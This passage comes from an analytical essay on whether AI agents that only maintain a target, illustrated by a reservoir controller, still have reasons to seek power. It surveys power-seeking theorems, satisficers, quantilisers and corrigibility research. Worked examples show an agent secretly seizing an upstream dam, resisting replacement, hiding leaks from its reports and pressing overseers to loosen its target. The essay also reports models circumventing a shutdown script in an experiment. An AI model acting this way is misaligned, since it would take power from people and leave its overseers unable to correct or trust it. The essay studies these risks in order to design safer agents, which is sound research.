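| Correct present error only | Opens the inlet in proportion to the shortfall and switches off at 70 | Adjusts the gates each day in proportion to the distance from 70 |

The agents at the top and bottom of the last column have the same aim and could look identical in an ordinary month. Suppose the level is 70 per cent and the forecast is mild. The corrector does nothing. The maximiser estimates a 99 per cent chance that the level will never leave the band, and calculates that a spare pump would raise this to 99.5. If nothing else counts in its score, it buys the pump and then looks for ways to raise the chance further.

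A maximiser with a maintenance aim can also do nothing, but only when no action would score higher. Wu and colleagues' rover, which searches for the best action it can find, waits if it has no errands and its battery is above the limit. In their simulation, waiting used no power and nothing else threatened the battery. A real reservoir is exposed to droughts, cracks and changes in council decisions, so a maximiser maintaining one would nearly always have some risk left to reduce.

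The corrector has no use for a spare pump, but it can't prepare for a flood either. Even with a few fixed responses to known warning signs, like the cow's, it still wouldn't compare plans. To prevent breaches nobody foresaw, the town would need an agent that forecasts and chooses among plans, and such an agent belongs in one of the upper two rows.

Anyone who claims that maintaining agents are safe therefore has to specify which cell of the table they mean. An agent that corrects present error will leave things alone while the level is in the band, but an agent that maximises its chance of staying in the band usually will not.

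## Whether an agent that only maintains still has reason to seek power

A maximiser that tries to keep the reservoir's water level inside its band would buy a spare pump to raise its chance of success by half a percentage point. Suppose another town owns a dam upstream and opens the gates whenever it likes, and the sudden changes in flow give the level a 1 per cent chance of leaving the band on any given day. The same reasoning could lead the agent to break into the dam's controls and run the gates itself, because that would cut the daily risk to 0.1 per cent.

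### The upstream dam

If one day's risk doesn't depend on another's, the chance of n days in a row without a breach is 0.99ⁿ when the agent leaves the dam alone and 0.999ⁿ when it takes over. Taking over raises the chance of avoiding a breach from 99 to 99.9 per cent for a single day, and from about 2.6 to about 69 per cent for a year.

The break-in might fail, though. Assume that the council would then lock the agent out and the level would be certain to leave the band. The last column of the table gives the highest chance of failure at which a maximiser would still try.

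| Days the agent looks ahead | Chance of no breach, dam left alone | Chance of no breach, dam seized | Highest chance of failure worth risking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| 7 | 93% | 99.3% | 6% |
| 30 | 74% | 97% | 24% |
| 365 | 2.6% | 69% | 96% |
| 3,650 | almost 0 | 2.6% | almost 100% |

An agent that looks one day ahead attempts the break-in at the dam only if success is almost certain, while one that looks a year ahead attempts it even if it expects to fail 24 times out of 25.

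The dam raises the chance of ten years without a breach by less than three percentage points, because a breach is very likely at some stage even with the dam. The agent is no safer for this, since it has almost nothing to lose by trying to take over the dam, and one dam is not enough for it. To have a 69 per cent chance of ten years without a breach, it would need to bring the daily risk down to 0.01 per cent, so it might also take over the farmers' pumps or build a stronger system to help it.

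The agent's surroundings matter as much as its horizon. If the other town ran its dam carefully and the daily risk was only 0.01 per cent, the agent would have a 96 per cent chance of getting through the year. Seizing the dam might cut the risk by nine-tenths, raising that chance to 99.6 per cent. This gain wouldn't justify an attempt with more than about a 3 per cent chance of failing.

Because of drawbacks like these, Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help with Gallow's projects, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take to make.

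Whether an agent seeks power also depends on how it chooses. A regulator that corrects only today's error doesn't compare plans, so it never considers seizing the dam. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of a year without a breach does compare plans, and in this case it is no safer than the maximiser. Leaving the dam alone gives a 2.6 per cent chance and seizing it gives only 69 per cent, so the agent has to look for a stronger plan.

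The band was the same in all these cases. It limits how much water the agent tries to hold, but not how certain the agent tries to be of holding that amount.

### Which premises a maintaining agent escapes

The convergence argument assumes that the agent cares about future outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a regulator that corrects only present error. But for an agent that forecasts, a maintenance aim gives more reason to seek power than many goals would. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Gathering resources would only delay the milk. An agent that maintains a reservoir, by contrast, always has some later day that it could make safer, so it has a continuing reason to gather resources.

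Engineers could limit the agent to planning one day ahead, but a town that wants to prevent floods will need it to plan further ahead.

The argument also assumes that survival, resources and unchanged aims make the favoured outcomes more likely. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that this requires an account of what promoting a goal means. If it means making the goal more likely to be achieved, seizing the dam promotes the goal of keeping the water level within its band. The assumption applies only partly to a maintaining agent, because extra water is no use to it once the reservoir is full enough, but money, information and control over other people's gates are still useful.

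Whether an agent has reason to keep its aims unchanged is more complicated. Suppose the council decides to move the band to 50 to 70 per cent. An agent that cares about the old band seems to have a reason to resist, like the chess robot whose engineer wanted it to value draughts. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to do what any of its goals requires. Gallow disagrees, and finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to protect them.

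An engineer might avoid the dispute by telling the agent to keep the level within whatever band the council has set. The agent would then have no reason to defend the old band. But if it is a maximiser, it would have a reason to persuade the council to set the band at 0 to 100 per cent, which the level could never leave.

The assumption that the agent picks whatever makes its favoured outcomes likelier holds for any maximiser, including one with a maintenance aim.

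The remaining assumption is that nothing the agent cares about weighs against seeking power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not do it even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Vickers's governors also have several relations to maintain at once. A reservoir agent modelled on them would care about its relationship with the town upstream as well as the water level, and seizing the dam would wreck that relationship.

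Whether this restrains the agent depends on how it combines its standards. Suppose it gets one point for each percentage point of its chance of going a year without a breach, and 40 points for staying on good terms with the other town. Leaving the dam alone scores 42.6 and seizing it scores about 69, so it seizes the dam. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a general result of this kind, which Thorstad discusses in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). If a maximiser can gain more elsewhere by taking a region's resources than the most it could lose in that region, then every best plan involves taking them.

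Thorstad replies that designers choose the weights, and that nothing in the theorem shows they would choose low ones. In the reservoir case, the bounded aim helps designers. The chance of a year without a breach can never rise by more than 100 percentage points, so if good relations are worth 101 points, no improvement in that chance can make up for losing them. There is no such ceiling for an agent that maximises total water delivered.

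But the agent might seize the dam in secret. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the other town finds out, the expected loss is only about 10 points, so the agent still takes the dam. To rule this out, the designer has to count the break-in as a failure whether or not anyone discovers it. Thorstad mentions side constraints, which are limits on what an agent may do that no gain can outweigh. The argument does not apply to an agent with a firm enough constraint against breaking into other people's dams, even if it plans years ahead.

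### Replacing the agent

Suppose the council decides to replace the agent with a cheaper one. An agent that cares only about the level compares its own chance of going a year without a breach with its successor's. If it puts its own chance at 69 per cent and its successor's at 50 per cent, it has reason to stop the replacement. If it puts its successor's chance at 80 per cent, it has reason to speed up the replacement.

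The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result, which Thorstad examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In Thornley's setup, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone pressing it, or try to get it pressed. He assumes five fairly standard conditions on how the agent chooses, and a sixth that it cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Under these conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it expects to prefer the results of staying on, and will reliably try to get it pressed if it expects to prefer the results of being off.

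If the aim covers only the level while the agent is in charge, an agent with the strict aim has an odd incentive to get itself switched off. Every extra day brings another chance of a breach, so its chance of a perfect record is 99 per cent if it leaves after one day and 2.6 per cent if it stays for a year.

An agent whose standards include the council's right to replace it doesn't meet Thornley's sixth condition. Thorstad compares this with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it until its owner says to drop it, and then prefers to drop it. Similarly, the reservoir agent can keep believing that it would do the job better than its successor and still hand over the controls when the council asks, because it counts refusal itself as a failure.

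Thorstad also argues that a request to shut down is evidence that something may be wrong. If the council tells the agent to stop, somebody may have found a crack in the reservoir wall, and even an agent that cares only about the water level should take that seriously. This is a good reason to expect the agent to comply when people are trying to prevent a catastrophe, which is the case that concerns Thorstad. It gives no reason to expect compliance when the council only wants to save money, because the agent learns nothing about the water from that request.

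The standard has to cover more than obeying requests. An agent could be willing to hand over control whenever the council asked, but leave leaks out of its weekly reports so that the council never asked. Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem therefore separately requires that the agent not try to prevent requests.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that adding all this to the agent's score as one more term can't work in general. Roughly, a "corrigible" agent lets people correct it or turn it off and doesn't deceive them about it. The proof covers environments in which the agent has an off switch and can also replace all its later rewards with a number higher than any it could otherwise earn. No single reward function gives a reward-maximising agent all five properties that define corrigibility in every such environment. The result applies to agents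 with a single score, so it doesn't rule out a design that never trades the council's right against the level.

An explicit standard can be enough to stop one language model from resisting shutdown but not another. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt also told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

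Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect as many coins as they could in whatever time they had, without preferring a long game to a short one. This removes the agent's reasons both to resist being switched off and to seek it. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up too much, because when it can extend a two-step game to five steps and collect more coins, it chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer game offers. A reservoir agent like this might be as likely to let its backup battery go flat as to recharge it.

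### States that want only to keep what they have

States are a human example of maintainers that seek power. The political scientist John Herz described how this happens in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry about attack, so each gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, and they gather power too. Herz called the result a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

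Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that states can end up worse off in this way even if they would all like to keep things as they are. A government that trusts its neighbour today can't be sure it will be able to trust the neighbour's next leader. A country that depends on imports has to make sure they would keep arriving during a war, and Jervis gives this as part of the reason Japan expanded into China and South-East Asia before the Second World War.

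Protecting one thing also creates more things to protect. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so the generals found a new area that Britain had to guard to protect the "gateways of India". Those gateways, he said, kept getting further from India. The same could happen to the reservoir agent. Once it depended on the upstream dam, it would need to guard the dam's power supply, and then whatever supplied the power.

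A means of defence can threaten others whatever its owner intends. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. By contrast, a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming law-abiding neighbours. Jervis attributes this difference partly to the kinds of protection available and partly to the lack of any international authority.

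A town's reservoir agent is closer to the householder. If the upstream town runs its dam badly, the council can negotiate or go to court, and the agent can leave the matter to them. The comparison with states becomes more worrying if agents belong to rival owners with no court over them, or if an agent is so capable that a court couldn't enforce a ruling against it.

Jervis's account also suggests how a designer might reduce the danger. States that can survive being cheated can wait to see what others do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with a stable government, took a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent. Austria had strong powers all round it and feared that revolutions abroad would spread, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics. An agent that must never let the level leave the band is in a position like Austria's, because a single breach is a permanent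 failure. A designer could instead require the agent only to bring the level back after a breach, which would allow it to wait before acting.

States also differ in how much they will give up for a little more security. Those that value it above everything else react to very small threats. After the First World War, France kept a larger army than Britain and moved faster against German assertiveness, which Jervis thinks may have made relations worse in the 1920s. An agent that maximises only its chance of staying in the band values security above everything else by design. By contrast, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in a discussion of AI that a state seeking power needn't destroy its competitors, because it may give at least a modest weight to the welfare of people living in them.

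The historical evidence is ambiguous, because it is hard to find a great power that wanted only to keep what it had. Jervis says that Germany's fleet before 1914 really was a weapon against Britain. Governments also find it hard to tell whether a rival wants only security. Jervis argues that British leaders in the 1930s were inclined to treat Hitler as someone with limited grievances, partly because they thought misplaced fear had helped cause the previous war. People overseeing an AI that had begun to gather power would likewise struggle to tell from its behaviour whether it meant to stop once it judged itself safe, and an agent that kept finding new gateways to defend might never stop.

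### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove that agents with most possible aims would seek power. The best-known result comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), and Turner later extended this work to agents that settle for a good enough outcome. Suppose an agent can switch itself off or go into one of two rooms, with eight possible states in all. If it values being off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, it switches itself off. But if the same values are shuffled among the states, most arrangements give the 3 to a different state, and the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved that, in this sense, most sets of values favour keeping more options open.

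Thorstad objects that the argument about catastrophe requires agents to take power over people, and resisting shutdown falls far short of that. Thorstad also argues that the result is easy to reverse. If the single "off" state is replaced with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, the theorem implies that the agent will tend to enter the network and never leave. Either agents would do this, which gives engineers a simple safety measure, or they wouldn't, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

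Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its values. Someone who would help an old lady across the road and would hate to rob her got those values from upbringing and experience, not just luck. Training might give a machine such values too.

These objections count against arguments based on what most possible agents would do. They don't affect the reservoir calculation, which concerns one agent with a known aim. But Thorstad also separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would be useful to many agents, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The calculation supports the first two for one kind of maintaining agent. It comes close to supporting the third only if the agent must control far more than a dam to get the certainty it seeks.

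Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more modest version of the thesis. Tarsney treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that we know nothing about its utility function except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If one position lets the agent do everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

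But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such an agent will favour. The proof compares two kinds of power over ten possible outcomes. The agent can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

An agent that finds nine of the outcomes excellent and one terrible does better by ruling out the terrible one, which guarantees it an excellent result. Boosting one of the excellent outcomes instead would give it only an 11 in 12 chance of an excellent result. An agent that likes just one outcome does better by boosting it, which gives the agent a 25 per cent chance of getting that outcome instead of 11 per cent. Tarsney calls the agent that likes nearly everything "easy to please", and notes that it particularly wants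 the power to protect itself against a few worst cases.

A maintaining agent's aim is easy to meet if most futures keep the water level in the band. The power it has reason to seek is then the power to block the other futures, and seizing the dam would let it block another town's decisions. A strict aim is harder to meet over a long period, because a single day outside the band counts as failure for the whole year.

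Tarsney also considers agents that could get near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. This would tempt most maximisers unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt had serious drawbacks. Both exceptions appear in the reservoir example. When the upstream town was careful, the agent had a 96 per cent chance of success without the dam, and even a small risk of failure deterred it from building one. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power.

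Gallow starts from similar ignorance about the agent's desires but finds less convergence. Such an agent would be somewhat more likely to leave less to chance, give itself more choices later, and keep its desires. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources. A regulator's main task, though, is to leave less to chance. Whether that requires survival depends on the case, and Gallow notes that a new and disruptive agent might make the future less predictable by staying alive.

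Tarsney leaves open what happens if agents also have preferences about their own actions. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seizing power might refuse it even when taking it would lead to outcomes the agent prefers, so we could not be certain that any agent would take power in a given situation. But someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so Tarsney suspects that such agents might still lean towards power on balance. Engineers building a maintaining agent would deliberately train it to be averse to power, so this argument from ignorance applies to their agent only if that training fails.

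## Satisficing: stopping at good enough

A maximiser can nearly always find some remaining risk to reduce, even when its only aim is to keep a reservoir's level within a set range. An engineer could try to restrain it by making it a satisficer, which accepts any option that reaches a set threshold and doesn't look for the best one. Herbert Simon developed the idea in two papers, from 1955 and 1956, to explain how people and animals choose when they can't examine every option.

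In one of his examples, a person selling a house sets a lowest acceptable price each day. If any offers reach it, the seller takes the highest of them, and otherwise keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. To find the best time to sell, the seller would have to know how likely every future offer was. Simon also let the threshold rise when acceptable options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, much as Vickers's failing institutions relax their idea of what is acceptable.

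A satisficer can behave differently from a maximiser that counts the cost of looking, which answers the objection that the two are really the same. Suppose the seller has an offer of £200,000 and expects one of £205,000 next week, and the delay would cost £1,000. The maximiser waits because it expects to end up £4,000 better off, while a satisficer with a threshold of £195,000 sells today.

This difference matters more for machines than for people. Simon's case for satisficing rested on limited time and computing power, and a fast computer can examine another million plans using almost none of either. If those limits are its only reason to stop, it will examine far more plans than a person would. A satisficer meant to be safe has to stop at the threshold even when it could easily keep searching.

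### Three agents that share the name

People use "satisficer" for at least three designs. One takes the first acceptable option it finds, as Simon's seller does. Another lists all the acceptable options and picks one at random. A third is a maximiser whose score stops rising at some level, so it isn't a satisficer in the sense defined above.

Suppose the council asks the reservoir agent to stock 100 sandbags by November. Each plan either delivers all the bags or fails completely, and the threshold is a 95 per cent chance of success. The last three columns give each agent's chance of choosing each plan. The agent that stops early considers the plans in the order shown.

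| Plan | Chance of success | First acceptable plan | Random acceptable plan | Capped maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask residents to fill bags | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order from the usual supplier | 96% | 100% | 25% | 0 |
| Order from two suppliers | 98% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Order from three suppliers | 99% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Order from three suppliers and take the next village's bags | 99.5% | 0 | 25% | 100% |

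The agent that stops early behaves well here only because its program lists the modest plans first. If the program listed the theft first, the agent would steal the bags. The threshold does not favour the plan with the least effort or the fewest side effects. A plan to build a maximiser and give it the task might also meet the threshold.

The random agent steals the bags a quarter of the time, but that figure depends on how its program divides up the plans. If the program lists taking the bags by van and by lorry as separate plans, two of the five acceptable plans are thefts, and the chance of theft rises to 40 per cent.

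The capped maximiser gets one point per bag, up to 100. It picks the theft because that plan has the highest expected score. It also has trouble stopping once the bags arrive. If it counts 100 bags but has a 1 per cent chance of being one short, its expected score is 99.99. A second count would catch nine out of ten such mistakes and let it order the missing bag, raising the expected score to 99.999. So it counts again, and then again. Penalising a surplus, as designers of homeostatic agents do, would discourage it from hoarding bags but give it no reason to stop counting them.

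A small penalty for each count would stop the counting. If the penalty were 0.005 points, the agent would make the second count, which gains 0.009, and skip the third, which gains 0.0009. But the designer would also have to set a penalty for using up anything else the agent might draw on, including the next village's goodwill.

### Why the number of options matters

One might expect an agent that settles for good enough to be less prone to seek power. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), tests this with three playing cards. Box A contains a diamond, and box B contains a heart and a spade. The agent may take one card. The cards are worth 10, 5 and 0 to it in some order, which gives six possible assignments. A maximiser takes the card worth 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the cards worth 10 and 5.

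| Diamond (box A) | Heart (box B) | Spade (box B) | Maximiser's chance of choosing from B | Satisficer's chance of choosing from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| | | Average | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Averaged over the six assignments, both agents choose from box B two-thirds of the time. Each card is worth 10 in two rows, 5 in two rows and 0 in two rows, so an agent that considers only the cards' values picks each card equally often overall. Box B holds two of the three cards, so it gets two-thirds of the choices. An agent that always took the worst card, or one that picked at random, would have the same average.

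Turner and Tadepalli (2022) generalised this into a theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. A way of choosing is "retargetable" from A to B if, whenever some assignment of values leads the agent to A, swapping those values around would lead it to B instead. Maximisers and random satisficers are both retargetable, but an agent that takes the diamond whatever the cards are worth is not. For a retargetable agent, if the larger set of options contains n copies of the smaller one, as box B contains two single cards, then at least n times as many assignments make the agent favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

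For the maximiser, four assignments favour box B and two favour box A. For the satisficer, two favour box B, none favours box A, and the other four are ties. According to a table caption in the paper, two-thirds of the assignments strictly favour the larger set for the satisficer too, but the table's figures show only one-third. The theorem still holds, because two is at least twice zero.

The paper replaces the cards with three endings to a game of Pac-Man. In one, a ghost kills Pac-Man immediately, and in the other two he survives to reach either a cherry or an apple. Because he survives in two of the three endings, most assignments favour survival, as Turner and colleagues had shown for maximisers in 2021.

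Thorstad's objection that we learn little about a particular agent by shuffling values applies here too. It is a good defence of a maximiser with known values, because such an agent takes the best option no matter how many others there are.

This reply is weaker as a defence of a random satisficer, because the satisficer's choices depend on the number of options even when its values stay fixed. Suppose ten plans would give the reservoir agent a high enough chance of keeping the level in its band. In one, the agent negotiates with the upstream town, and in the other nine it takes over the town's dam in slightly different ways. A satisficer that picks among them at random would take over the dam nine times out of ten. A maximiser would negotiate if that plan scored even slightly higher than the rest.

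Turner and Tadepalli worry about agents that score final outcomes. They think an agent that scores its immediate actions, as one built around conduct might, is "less concerning, but also less practically useful". In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose only climbing down the ladder avoids death. Survival adds nothing to the score of an agent that values the actions themselves, so under most assignments of value to the five actions, it will do something else and die.

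### Quantilisers

The random satisficer is equally likely to pick any acceptable plan, so it is more likely to pick a bad plan that comes in nine versions than a good plan that comes in one. Jessica Taylor's 2016 quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability before the agent considers how well it scores. The base might be a record of what careful people do in the same job. The quantiliser ranks actions by expected score, keeps the top part of the base, and picks from it at random in proportion to the base probabilities.

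Suppose an engineer has 1,000 plans that the reservoir's human operators made in ordinary months, and treats each as equally likely. A 10 per cent quantiliser ranks them, keeps the best 100 and picks one of those at random. One of the 1,000 plans has a flaw nobody has noticed: it would flood a farm and cost £1 million. The expected cost of flooding from an operator's plan is therefore £1,000. If the flawed plan ranks in the top 100, the quantiliser has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it, which raises the expected cost to £10,000. If the flawed plan ranked first, a maximiser would pick it every time, at a cost of £1 million.

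The same arithmetic gives a general bound. A quantiliser that keeps a fraction q of the base can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was, so

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base

for any harm that one can measure as a cost of zero or more. The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is or include it in the agent's score. This is the main attraction of the design, since the harms people forget to include are the ones that make maximisers dangerous.

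But the bound depends on how safe the base is. If one in ten of the operators' plans would flood the farm, those plans could make up the entire top tenth, and the quantiliser would then be certain to choose one. Actions that were safe when operators took them may also be harmful when a machine does. An operator who phones the upstream town to ask for a slower release does no harm, but a thousand copies of an agent making the same call could jam the town's switchboard.

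Small risks also accumulate. Over 100 independent monthly decisions, the operators have about a 10 per cent chance of flooding the farm at least once, while the quantiliser's chance could be 63 per cent. The engineer could have the quantiliser choose a single plan for the whole period, so that the factor of ten applied only once, but would then need a trusted base of plans each covering more than eight years.

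A larger fraction tightens the bound but makes the agent less capable. At 100 per cent, the quantiliser only imitates the operators. At 0.1 per cent, it always takes the best of their 1,000 plans, and the bound allows up to a thousand times as much harm as the operators would cause. Whatever the fraction, it never finds a plan that no operator would have tried, which rules out some disasters but also some useful inventions.

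Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also covers quantilisers, but only those whose base distribution makes every option equally likely. If the base distribution is human behaviour and operators almost never seize dams, nine ways to seize a dam have very little probability in total.

### Agents with aspirations

A satisficer accepts any plan that meets its threshold, however far the plan exceeds it, so if any plan is acceptable, the most extreme one is too. The SatisfIA project, which Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents whose targets can have an upper limit as well as a lower one. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives an algorithm for such an agent.

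The user measures outcomes on one or more scales and specifies an "aspiration set" of all acceptable expected totals. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than €1 each. The set contains every combination of apples, oranges and money that fits. The agent never merges the three numbers into one score, so it has no exchange rate between money and fruit.

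The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before it starts, the agent finds a few "reference policies". A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every state. With one scale, two policies are enough: the one with the lowest expected total and the one with the highest. Some mixture of the two reaches any total in between. With two scales the agent needs three policies, whose expected totals form the corners of a triangle, and each further scale adds another.
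2. In each state, the agent freely picks one candidate action from everything it could do. It also picks others that would move the expected total towards each of the reference policies.
3. It gives each candidate an aspiration of its own. It does this by shifting the current aspiration, and shrinking it if necessary, until it fits within what the reference policies could still reach after that action.
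4. It finds probabilities for the candidates that keep the average of their aspirations inside the current one, with the freely chosen action as likely as possible. It then draws an action and carries it out.
5. When it sees the result, it works out an aspiration for the new state and repeats the process.

Suppose the reservoir agent has two days to pump in an expected total of between 9 and 11 million litres, and the pump can deliver 0, 4 or 8 million litres a day. On the first day its free choice is 4. The expected two-day total could then be anything from 4 to 12, which covers the whole aspiration, so the agent pumps 4 and keeps the aspiration unchanged.

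On the second day it needs between 5 and 7 more, and no single setting pumps that amount. Suppose its free choice is 4 again. It shifts the aspiration down to 4, shrinks it to that single value, and looks for an action above the needed range to balance it, which is 8. Pumping 4 with a probability of three-quarters and 8 with a probability of one-quarter gives an average of 5, which brings the expected total to 9, just inside the aspiration.

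Dima and colleagues proved that this procedure always meets the aspiration in expectation if the agent's model of its surroundings is correct, the reference policies make the aspiration reachable, and the task ends after a finite number of steps. A maintenance aim has no end, so an engineer would have to divide it into periods, such as years.

The guarantee covers only the average outcome. In the pumping example, the actual total is either 8 or 12, and both lie outside the range the council wanted. An agent asked for an expected water level of 70 per cent could toss a coin to decide between draining the reservoir to 40 per cent and filling it to 100. Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent should favour actions that reduce this variation.

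The user can also state an aspiration as a set of probabilities, which suits maintenance better. The council could ask for at least a 95 per cent chance of staying inside the band for a year, and at most a 0.1 per cent chance that the agent enters another town's systems. As with any firm constraint, somebody has to think of the second condition in advance.

An upper limit on certainty does not make that condition unnecessary, because it removes the agent's reason to seize the dam without ruling the seizure out. With a careful town upstream, the reservoir agent had a 96 per cent chance of a year without a breach if it left the dam alone. If the council asked for a chance between 95 and 97 per cent, the agent would not need to seize the dam. But it could still do so and then run the dam carelessly enough to bring the chance back down to 97 per cent.

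The council also has to set a target that ordinary means can achieve. If the town upstream is careless, only an extreme plan could reach 95 per cent.

How the agent makes its free choice in the second step determines whether it avoids such plans when it doesn't need them. Dima and colleagues think that picking at random gives some protection, because "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". This is plausible if harmful actions are rare, but the nine plans for taking over the dam show how it could fail. Dima and colleagues also suggest that the agent could stay close to a default policy, perhaps one learned from watching people, which would work much like a quantiliser's base.

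Another of their criteria penalises "disordering potential", the highest entropy, or unpredictability, that the agent could give to the future course of events. If the reservoir agent could use its own gates to bring about eight different courses of events over a week, its disordering potential would be 3 bits. If control of the dam allowed eight variations on each of these, there would be 64 possible courses, or 6 bits, so the criterion counts against seizing the dam. Dima and colleagues would use such a measure to make the seizure less likely, but they advise against minimising it strictly, since that would bring back the dangers of optimisation.

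A weakness of the measure is that it depends on the number of futures, regardless of how bad they are. Thorstad's network of harmless states, in which an agent only counts sheep, would have a very high disordering potential. A button that irreversibly flooded a town would add only one future to the original eight, raising the figure from 3 bits to about 3.2.

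## Homeostatic agents and how they have performed

A homeostatic agent tries to keep several variables near their setpoints, and it treats having too much of something as a failure, just as it does having too little. The capped maximiser that stocked 100 sandbags would have lost nothing by ordering a thousand more, but a homeostatic agent would lose points for every extra bag. Researchers have built agents of this kind and tested them in experiments.

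### Reward as the reduction of drive

In reinforcement learning, an agent finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The designer usually decides what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived it from an animal's needs instead. Their agent has several internal variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a setpoint. Its "drive" measures how far it is from all the setpoints together:

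D = (Σ |setpointᵢ − levelᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The modeller chooses the powers n and m. If both are 2, drive is straight-line distance, so an animal that is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of food has a drive of √(9 + 16) = 5.

The reward for an outcome is how much it lowers the drive. Drinking 3 units of water takes the animal's drive from 5 to 4, a reward of 1. Eating 4 units of food instead takes it from 5 to 3, a reward of 2. Once the animal has met both needs, another unit of food raises its drive from 0 to 1, so the reward is −1.

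Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking this reward amounts to staying near the setpoints, provided the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose it multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Over an unlimited run, the rewards then add up to

total = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. The agent can't change D₀, so it can raise the total only by keeping its later drives low.

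Without discounting, the proof fails. An agent that wanders 20 units from its setpoint and comes straight back gets −20 and then +20. If γ is 0.9, the trip costs it 2 points, but if γ is 1 the trip costs nothing, even if the agent nearly dies on the way. (Discounting was a problem for the strict aim of never leaving a band. Keeping the discounted sum of deviations low is a different aim, which tolerates a short breach.)

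The agent also learns to act before anything has gone wrong. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modelled, animals were injected with alcohol each day after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but the drop faded over eight days as the animals learned to counteract it. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent rewarded for reducing its drive learned the same response.

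Such an agent will let its error grow for a while if that lowers the total. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a fever, which takes the body away from its normal temperature but helps it fight an infection. Similarly, a reservoir agent could accept a short quarrel with the upstream town if that reduced its total error.

So a homeostatic agent trained in this way is still a maximiser. It learns the actions that maximise the sum of its future rewards, as *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* makes explicit. It differs from the chess robot in that its score has a peak.

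### Pihlakas's formula

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, has argued since 2017 that AI designers should use homeostatic aims to make their systems safer. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, a blog post by Pihlakas, suggests a simple reward:

reward = −Σ wᵢ × (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

Each variable has a target and a weight w, and the agent loses points in proportion to the square of each variable's distance from its target. The highest possible reward is zero, which the agent receives when every variable is on target.

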